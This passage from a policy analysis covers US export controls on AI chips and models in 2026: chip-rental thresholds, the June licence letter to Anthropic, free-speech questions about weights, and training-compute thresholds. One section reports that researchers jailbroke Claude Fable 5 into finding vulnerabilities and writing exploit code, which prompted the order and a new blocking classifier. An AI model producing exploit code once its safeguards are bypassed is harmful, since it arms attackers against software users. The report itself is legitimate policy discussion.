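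A seller has to meet several conditions. According to the Federal Register, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States for use there. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to such customers, for example, it could send at most 200,000 to China and Macau. The sales must not take factory capacity away from chips for American users. The Chinese buyer also has to screen its customers so that prohibited organisations don't gain remote access to the chips.

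Half of American sales is a generous limit if the aim is to keep Chinese developers short of computing power. In the example, China would receive four times as many high-end chips as the AI Diffusion Rule's standard cap allowed a country like Poland over three years. The change also weakens one argument for the weights control, that stolen weights were a shortcut for developers who couldn't get enough chips. Chinese developers need that shortcut less if they can buy more chips, although they still gain by stealing a model better than their own.

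BIS can still veto each sale, and case-by-case review does not commit it to approving any. The January policy is best read as allowing the government to trade chips for other things it wants from China.

### Licences for five countries

The November 2026 rule tightened controls where BIS thought chips were being diverted. Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also restored the pre-2025 licence requirements for other groups of countries, including China and the Gulf states.

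Buyers headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries are exempt from the licence requirement for the five countries, as long as the seller reports the shipments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the seller must do so monthly. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company would need one. The AI Diffusion Rule limited how much of their computing power US companies could place in such countries, but those limits no longer apply.

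Poland, Portugal and most of the other EU members that complained in 2025 fare much better, with no cap and no licence requirement based on their location. The five countries at least know what BIS accuses them of, which Poland never did. BIS threatened any country that tolerates evasion with harsher measures, including import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

The choice of countries came amid an investigation into whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of being slow to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. The following week BIS (2026) announced the new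 rule and stated that it had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

BIS also made it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to show that an advanced chip is not meant for a data centre. This affects chips designed by companies in countries that face a licence requirement. BIS aims to stop these companies from having restricted chips made in a third country.

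### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Under the other main part of the rule, BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips abroad if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power (more than 12,000,000 in total TPP) to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS will review applications case by case.

The rule attaches a condition to the chips. BIS did not declare that renting out computing power is an export, which would have contradicted its letters of 2009 and 2014. The condition also applies to chips already abroad, because BIS treats a change in their use as a transfer that may need a licence. If a data centre in Warsaw buys 5,000 H100s for Polish customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a company from Shanghai, the operator needs a licence at that point, even though the chips have not moved.

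Data centres that were providing such services before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also makes contestable claims about whether some of these earlier arrangements were legal. The exemption for US companies in the five countries doesn't cover this requirement, so Microsoft's Malaysian data centre would also need a licence to serve a large Chinese customer.

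On its face, the rule doesn't apply when a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, because no chip is exported. BIS describes the control as directed at overseas data centres. A bill introduced by Representative Michael Lawler, which has passed the House, would extend the export control law to remote access.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule closes much of the loophole the committee had complained about in January 2025. Its effectiveness will also depend on data centres finding out who ultimately owns their customers, since Chinese developers have a strong incentive to hide their ownership behind Singaporean shell companies.

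### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying by the bit length gives its TPP:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

The new threshold therefore comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

At full speed, 758 H100s perform about 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a realistic training run might use 40 percent of that, or 3 × 10^17. The time needed to reach the old threshold for weights is then:

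10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about 10.6 years

Nobody would train a model that way, because the run would take more than five years even with 8-bit numbers, which would roughly double the speed of the 758 chips without changing their TPP. A developer that wants to finish in about four months needs around 25,000 H100s, which together have 33 times the permitted TPP.

The threshold is therefore far below what a Chinese developer would need to train a 10^26 model on rented chips, but it still allows some serious training. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024 and among the best open-weight models of its time, uses about 37 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which 758 H100s could perform in a little over four months.

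A low threshold also makes sense if BIS is worried about the use of finished models. A model the size of Llama 3.1, stored at one byte per parameter, fits on a server with eight H100s. A data centre could run about 94 copies for Chinese customers without a licence, and each copy can serve many people at once. That capacity is ample for a company's office work but limited for a national surveillance system.

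Dividing the work among several data centres is only a limited way around the threshold, because BIS adds together "linked" data centres, which are connected so that they share resources and work as a single whole. Training one large model requires chips to exchange results constantly, so sites connected well enough to do this would probably count as linked. Running copies of a finished model is much easier to divide, because the copies don't need to communicate.

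### Capacity is not the same as training compute

TPP measures how fast a set of chips can work, while the 10^26 threshold measured how much work went into training a model. To calculate a model's training compute from a data centre's TPP, one also needs to know how long the training took, how busy the chips were and what precision they used.

Most of the AI Diffusion Rule's capacity limits counted chips delivered. A buyer could use the full allowance for small orders every year and build up a large cluster. The new threshold counts the capacity a data centre makes available to Chinese companies, so it does not reset each January.

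A limit on capacity applies much earlier than one on training compute. If a Chinese developer rents 25,000 H100s in Malaysia, the data centre needs a licence before training starts. The developer would not reach 10^26 operations until nearly four months into training, and ECCN 4E091 would have controlled only the finished weights. Regulating capacity is therefore better for officials who want to prevent a model from being created.

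Chip capacity is also easier for a data centre to check than training compute. An operator knows how many chips it has rented to a customer. To calculate a model's training compute, it would also have to know what ran on those chips and for how long, whether the customer did more training elsewhere, and how much synthetic data from other models went into the model. A customer has fewer ways to disguise capacity, though the operator still has to know who that customer is.

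The drawback is that a capacity limit applies regardless of what the chips are used for. A Chinese carmaker that rents 1,000 H100s to simulate crashes exceeds the limit, and its data centre needs a licence even though no one is training a language model. BIS dealt with the most obvious harmless case by exempting commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or posts to show a user. An operator that relies on the exemption still has to find out what its customer is running. A threshold of 10^26 training operations would not have applied to either the carmaker or the recommender company.

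A capacity limit also does not cover computing power from other sources. A Chinese developer could do most of its training on chips in China and rent 700 H100s abroad for the rest. The data centre abroad would stay below its limit however large the finished model was. ECCN 4E091 counted all the training, wherever it took place, so the same model would have exceeded its threshold. But it could have controlled the weights only if they came under US jurisdiction, which would have been doubtful for a model finished in China on Chinese chips.

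Better training methods weaken both kinds of limit. If developers learn to match today's best model with a tenth of the operations, they can do it on a tenth of the chips in the same time. Faster chips don't weaken the capacity limit in the same way, because it is stated in TPP, so fewer of them are needed to reach it. About 300 GB200s would reach 12,000,000 TPP, compared with 758 H100s.

The capacity limit no longer restricts a model once training ends. If BIS licenses the Malaysian data centre, perhaps because the Chinese customer has promised to build only a translation service, the customer can copy the finished weights to Shanghai and stop renting the chips. In 2025, moving a large closed model from Malaysia to Shanghai would have required a second licence from BIS, with a presumption of denial.

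## Export orders on named models

The Commerce Department restricted two AI models by letter while declining to enforce the weights control. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it needed a licence to export its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Lutnick lifted the requirement 18 days later.

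The order did not depend on the models' training compute. The department also applied it to use of a model over the internet, which BIS had chosen not to control in January 2025.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

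The trouble began with a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

Lutnick's letter, which arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday, required a licence to send the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement covered some of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, as Reuters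 reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. BIS uses such letters to tell one company that a particular export needs a licence, without first publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes them as a fairly regular tool against chip sales to China. Those letters usually concern specific buyers, and no earlier letter had covered every foreigner.

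Lutnick cited two provisions:

- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

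*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the two sides' very different accounts of the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

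Anthropic later tested this claim and reported that GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own older Claude Opus 4.8 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. But the government published no evidence for its side, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's.

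### How Anthropic got the models back

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. First, on 26 June, he dropped the licence requirement for sending Mythos to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but Fable stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

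On 30 June he lifted the requirement for both models. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes what Anthropic had agreed to do in return:

- detect security risks proactively and report them;
- work with the government on release protocols for its current and future models;
- disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos.

Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments", as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

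Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to Fable. Anthropic says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also leads to more refusals of harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research.

The commitment on future models matters more than the classifier. A technical fix would have dealt with the jailbreak that prompted the order. Anthropic agreed to protocols for releasing models it hadn't built yet, which gave officials a say in later launches, backed by the threat of another letter.

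### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that was supposed to handle such cases by agreement. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

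He also told agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

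Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing of new AI models. Legally, the letter to Anthropic does not contradict this clause, which only prevents officials from using the order as authority for licensing. Lutnick relied on the 2018 Act, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. Critics still see the letter as flatly contradicting a promise, and the clause was a very poor guide to what developers should expect.

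OpenAI was the next company affected. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 in three sizes, but gave access only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 partner companies and that the government had approved them. OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, saying it keeps good tools from people who defend computer systems and from others.

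The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI had received a request rather than an order, but it came two weeks after Anthropic had to withdraw its best models, so OpenAI had good reason to comply.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public still didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether developers that join may still share models with foreign governments. Without the text, outsiders can't tell what a developer gives up by joining or what happens to one that doesn't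 join.

### The two controls compared

| | ECCN 4E091 | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training with 10^26 or more operations, unless published models had caught up | A letter naming two models, after a report of a jailbreak |
| Weights or access | Unpublished weights only; online use stayed free | The models themselves, including use over the internet |
| Who was affected | Any developer with a large enough closed model under US jurisdiction, and anyone wanting a copy | Anthropic and all foreign persons; in practice, every user |
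| Notice | A published rule, with 120 days before most duties began | None; the order took effect at once |
| Exceptions | Storage abroad by companies from 19 listed countries; their permanent staff in the United States | None at first; two weeks later, approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos only |
| Review of applications | Presumed denial for companies based outside the listed countries, presumed approval for the rest | No published policy; Lutnick could change or end the requirement by letter |

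The department could still have enforced the weights control against any Anthropic model above the threshold, though some commentary on the June order treats the control as already repealed.

The weights control would not have helped with the jailbreak, because Fable's users never received its weights and the exemption for permanent employees would have covered most of Anthropic's foreign staff. BIS had designed the control to stop people from copying a model, whereas Lutnick wanted to stop people from using one whose safeguards he didn't trust.

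### Is using a hosted model an export?

Under BIS's advisory opinions on cloud computing, Anthropic exports nothing when a person in Toronto asks Fable a question. The order could lawfully apply to that person only if the department had another legal basis for treating the exchange as an export.

The department's authority is clearest over the weights, which Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the "actual technology item itself". Letting foreign staff work with them is a deemed export. But that theory covers only employees, and it could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

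To reach customers, the government could argue that the model's answers are technology. Under the EAR, technology includes information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An engineer who emails a foreign company instructions for building such an item is exporting technology, and the same reasoning seems to apply if a chatbot writes the instructions. Rozenshtein finds this argument plausible for dangerous answers. But most answers are recipes, essays and ordinary code, so to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to argue that Anthropic's filters can't block the dangerous ones, which was the point in dispute.

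Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick didn't make this argument. He named the models, not particular outputs, and didn't identify any controlled item that the outputs would help someone build. The outputs also didn't exist yet, and BIS has said that merely potential access to technology is not a release of it.

The government could instead argue that access to Fable amounts to a slow transfer of the technology if a Chinese company can use enough of its answers to reproduce much of the model, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay counters that the deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct their source code. The comparison is imperfect because distillation has become a bigger commercial problem than that kind of reconstruction. But the distillation argument would apply to every good chatbot,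 so accepting it would give the department licensing power over the whole industry's foreign sales.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an alert from a law firm, adds two objections:

- The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, whose supporters evidently thought BIS lacked power over remote access.
- The provision on military intelligence concerns specific countries. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's hacking abilities could interest foreign spies, but it knows of no precedent for using the provision against every foreign person.

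The bill is weaker evidence that the agency lacks this power than it may seem, since legislators sometimes pass a law to settle doubt about a power an agency may already have. The mismatch between the provision and the order is harder to dismiss, because a risk that Chinese military intelligence will get a model doesn't obviously justify requiring a licence for a civilian user in Portugal.

Some lawyers thought the need for speed justified the order's breadth. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that officials who fear a dangerous release should stop it first and settle the technical merits afterwards. Acting first is a sensible way to use a power the department has, but this argument doesn't show that the power extends to hosted access.

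Four House members, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817 for identifying emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

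Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. It sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 Act. Lutnick lifted the order a week later, so there was little left for a court to block.

Judging by the published arguments, the critics have the stronger case about hosted access in general. In November 2026, BIS itself took a safer approach and restricted computing services for Chinese companies by attaching conditions to the chips.

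### Are weights speech?

A licence requirement can also raise a constitutional problem. American courts are especially suspicious of *prior restraints*, rules that make people get the government's permission before they speak. If sharing weights is speech, a control like ECCN 4E091 might be a prior restraint.

The leading cases come from an earlier dispute over encryption. In the 1990s the government required an export licence to post encryption software online, and Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish a program called Snuffle. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him in 1999, holding that his source code was expressive and the licensing scheme an unlawful prior restraint. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued another, but according to Lawfare, other courts have still cited it widely. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000),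 the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it allowed courts to consider what the code does when judging a restriction on it.

Developers have more to prove after a February 2026 Third Circuit ruling on a company that wanted to distribute files for 3D-printing guns. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that code can be protected speech, but found that the company hadn't presented enough facts to show that its code was expressive.

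Weights look less like speech than any of this code. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, but nobody can read billions of learned numbers and find out what their author thinks. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on the legal risks of licensing AI models, concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms but not the weights.

The best argument on the other side is about what models produce. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Bartholdi (2026) relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about how social media companies select and arrange posts. He argues that AI companies make similar editorial choices when they pick training data and design safeguards. He also relies on decisions that protect people's right to receive information, whatever its source.

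A developer could stretch the editorial argument to cover weights, since its editorial choices are encoded in them. The argument fits the June order much better, because that order cut Americans off from a source of information, even though Lutnick had aimed it at foreigners. The government would reply that it was restricting a hacking tool and had no interest in the ideas Fable expressed, and *Junger* gives that reply some support.

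ECCN 4E091 largely avoided the free-speech problem in Bernstein's case. Bernstein wanted to publish his program, and the weights control exempted anything a developer published. A company that sends a secret file to a bank in São Paulo under a confidentiality agreement has a much weaker claim that the government is silencing it. Controls on open weights would be easier to challenge on those grounds. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the government only limited ways to regulate open weights.

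No court has settled whether weights are speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. When the government licenses speech, courts normally expect clear standards, a short deadline for decisions and quick access to a judge. A published control could include all three. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic set no deadline for a decision and gave no criteria for approval.

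### Are individual orders more precise?

In principle, an official who can name a model doesn't need to use training compute as a proxy for danger. Under a threshold of 10^26 operations, a large model that is bad at hacking counts as riskier than a small one that is good at it. Officials chose Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6 because of what the models could do, and they could act within days of learning something new.

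If Anthropic's tests are right, several other models could do everything the Amazon researchers had shown Fable doing, and Lutnick restricted none of them. One was Chinese, so restricting Fable was unlikely to keep this ability from Chinese military intelligence. The government may have feared that the same trick would unlock more of Mythos's abilities. Anthropic denied that the trick had done so, and officials published no evidence to the contrary.

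The order was a crude remedy because export law sorts people by nationality and location, and an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a Russian one. It restricted the wrong group for its apparent purpose, and it protected Americans from each other only because Anthropic couldn't separate American users from foreign ones. *The Anthropic episode*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, similarly describes a contested safety intervention "carried out through the wrong instrument".

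Under the weights control, ECCN 4E091, BIS used a rough measure to choose models but restricted only the transfer of their weights, so developers could still sell access to everyone. Case-by-case orders can be better at identifying dangerous models, but the one the department issued in June 2026 did far more collateral damage than ECCN 4E091 would have done.

### Are they less predictable and easier to abuse?

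Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks to test Fable's safeguards, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release. Three days later Anthropic had to withdraw the model, so even a developer that cooperated closely couldn't foresee the order. Since all software has vulnerabilities, R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch for American AI labs that it can use whenever someone reports one.

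A developer could not have predicted whether its model would be the subject of a letter. ECCN 4E091 wasn't very clear either, but a developer could have read the rule in advance, calculated its training compute and planned where to keep its weights.

The suspicion of abuse comes from Anthropic's relations with the administration. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Lutnick's letter became public, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. In August federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported. The government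 was expected to contest the ruling.

That was a different measure, taken by another department, and the evidence that Lutnick was retaliating is weak. The warning came from Amazon, which loses money when Anthropic does. Officials soon asked OpenAI to limit its release as well, and Lutnick lifted the order within three weeks. Even the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposes the new system, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

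It objects that outsiders can't tell whether an administration is acting out of political or financial self-interest. In its hypothetical examples, an administration secretly gives one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refuses the other's, or holds back a company's model while a competitor in which the president's family has invested goes ahead. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but because the framework is unpublished and the letters are private, the public might never find out if it did.

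The criticism also comes from the right. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post published on 26 June by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, presents the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation that the executive order is a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its author had used that description when Trump signed the order.

A compute trigger also leaves officials some discretion. Under ECCN 4E091, BIS could still have approved one company's licence and refused another's. But it couldn't choose which companies needed a licence, because the same threshold applied to Anthropic, OpenAI and any developer the president favoured. There is therefore a strong case that individual orders are less predictable and easier to abuse, even if Lutnick's own motives were good.

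Some of this comes from secrecy, which the department could end without going back to counting operations. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary classification for items not yet on the control list. A developer could then test its own model before release. The classified tests in Trump's executive order also measure ability directly, but a developer has to ask the government whether its model exceeds the threshold.

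## Whether 10^26 operations still picks out the models that matter

When BIS wrote ECCN 4E091, it assumed that the models most worth controlling are those that take the most computation to train. That was roughly right in January 2025. By December 2026 Anthropic had trained some of the most capable models in the world with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the weights control might have missed them even if BIS had kept and enforced it.

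### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Leonie Koessler made the standard defence in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), arguing that a count of training operations works best as an initial filter for finding models that regulators should examine more closely. A developer can apply it before training starts, whereas capability tests need a model to test. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) makes the more modest case that compute is an easy but imperfect way to identify possibly dangerous models in advance.

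A high threshold also spares small developers. On 2024 hardware, 10^26 operations took about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. A company that can spend that much on one training run can also afford legal advice on export rules. The Reason Foundation, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, accepts in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* that the same threshold, combined with a revenue test, gives California's law a clear and narrow scope for now.

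This defence suits a reporting rule better than it suits ECCN 4E091. A filter should lead to a closer examination, and Heim and Koessler didn't want the compute threshold alone to determine a developer's obligations. Under the weights control, nobody would have examined what a model above the threshold could do, except to compare it with open models. BIS would have presumed approval or denial based on where the recipient was headquartered.

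Early measurement also matters less for export controls than for rules about how companies train models, which need a number that exists before training. An export control applies when somebody ships finished weights, and by then there is a model to test.

### Ability that the count misses

BIS conceded in 2025 that better methods let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations. Some of the improvement comes from better architectures and cleaner data in the main training run, but much of it now comes after that run.

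In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks and its developer adjusts the weights to favour whatever worked. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports figures from Anthropic that show how much difference this can make. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its main training run. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

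ECCN 4E091 counted the operations spent on reinforcement learning, so developers couldn't have used it to keep operations out of the total. But the control treated an operation spent on reinforcement learning as equal to one spent on predicting text, even though the first may add much more ability.

Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability, although BIS's provision on synthetic data would have covered some distillation, at least when one company had trained both the original model and the distilled one.

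A rough calculation illustrates Kanan's objection about computation at the time of use. A model with 37 billion active parameters uses about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token. If it generates 100,000 tokens of reasoning before answering a hard question, that reasoning takes about 7.4 × 10^15 operations, less than a billionth of the 10^26 threshold. Longer reasoning can therefore make the same weights much more useful with very little computation compared with training.

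This objection is weaker against an export control, though, because the more a model's ability depends on computation at the time of use, the less useful its weights are to someone who can't get chips. That dependence also strengthens the case for controlling the chips.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provided the most direct evidence against the threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said that many of the models took far fewer than 10^26. The next day, the pseudonymous commenter backslashN (2026) pointed out in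 *backslashN's Shortform* that these figures include reinforcement learning and other later training.

In early 2025, Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not count as a 10^26 model and that future models would be "much bigger", according to a note relayed by Willison (2025). Its later models may well have been bigger, but most of those released in 2026 still did not reach 10^26.

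Kaplan also thought that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single training run above 10^26 operations, even if it put no limits on its own research. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The company with the most chips may therefore still build the best model, but it uses many of those chips to find better methods, and those operations don't appear in any one model's total.

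Kaplan's statement does not specify which Claude models were below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from public information, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 having taken more than 10^26 operations. He roughly estimates that the model underlying both took 3 × 10^26, and he thinks methods developed since then would let Anthropic match that model with about 10^26.

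BIS might also have counted a model's training operations differently from Anthropic. Suppose Anthropic trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on private text generated by a larger closed model that took 3 × 10^26 to train. Anthropic could truthfully say that the training run was below 10^26. Under the synthetic-data provision, BIS would have put the total above 3.6 × 10^26 and required a licence to export the weights. If Anthropic makes its smaller models this way, the control would have covered more of them than Kaplan's statement suggests.

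Anthropic has an interest in the matter too, because it has been asking governments since June to set the threshold at 10^25. But evidence from a competitor supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, assessments did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI had put Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, a figure it marked as speculative and which Kaplan's remark suggests may be too high. If these estimates are roughly right, xAI used at least three times as many operations for Grok 4 as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4, without gaining a clear lead.

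### Sixfold a year

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that efficiency rose about sixfold a year, meaning that reaching a given ability took about a sixth as many operations each year as the year before. This is somewhat faster than earlier studies had found. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months, so measuring this progress requires comparing models that took different tests. The paper did this by putting the difficulty of benchmarks and the ability of models on one scale. Models that took two benchmarks show how much harder one is than the other, and this links models that never took the same test.

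About 1.9 years passed between the publication of the AI Diffusion Rule and early December 2026. At sixfold a year, the gain over that time is:

6^1.9 ≈ 30

A model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would therefore take, by December 2026:

10^26 ÷ 30 ≈ 3 × 10^24

That is about as much compute as DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre abroad needs no licence to rent enough chips for it to a Chinese company.

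The calculation is only an illustration. It extends an average from past models into a period the study didn't cover, and it assumes that every developer has the best methods, although companies keep many of them secret. Some improvements work well only in very large training runs, so a developer with a small cluster may not get the full thirtyfold gain. The estimate is also about benchmark scores, and two models with the same score can differ greatly in how much they know about a subject such as virology, partly because a small model has less room to store facts.

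Even if efficiency rose only threefold a year, the same model would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations by December 2026, and at tenfold a year it would take 1.3 × 10^24. All of these figures are far below BIS's threshold, so a closed model as good as the ones BIS had in mind in January 2025 could now be exempt.

### How many models are above 10^26

The number of models above the threshold was growing, even as some of the best models were falling below it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated that Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26. It projected about 10 notable models above the threshold by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projection for 2027 ranged from about 10 if investment fell short of expectations to about 80 if it boomed.

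These projections cover notable models, such as those that stand out for their performance or cost. Epoch AI counted each main training run once, so a model and its later versions are a single entry. It also assumed that the largest run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that Anthropic, at least, contributed fewer models to the total than outsiders would have guessed.

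Estimates of the operations needed to train a leading model now differ by more than a factor of ten. On 30 November, four days before Kaplan's post, David Sacks associated leading models with about 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks and Kaplan could both be right if other companies train much larger models than Anthropic usually does. That would be a problem for the threshold, because it would cover one company's best model and exempt a rival's equally good one.

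### Which 2026 models BIS would have controlled

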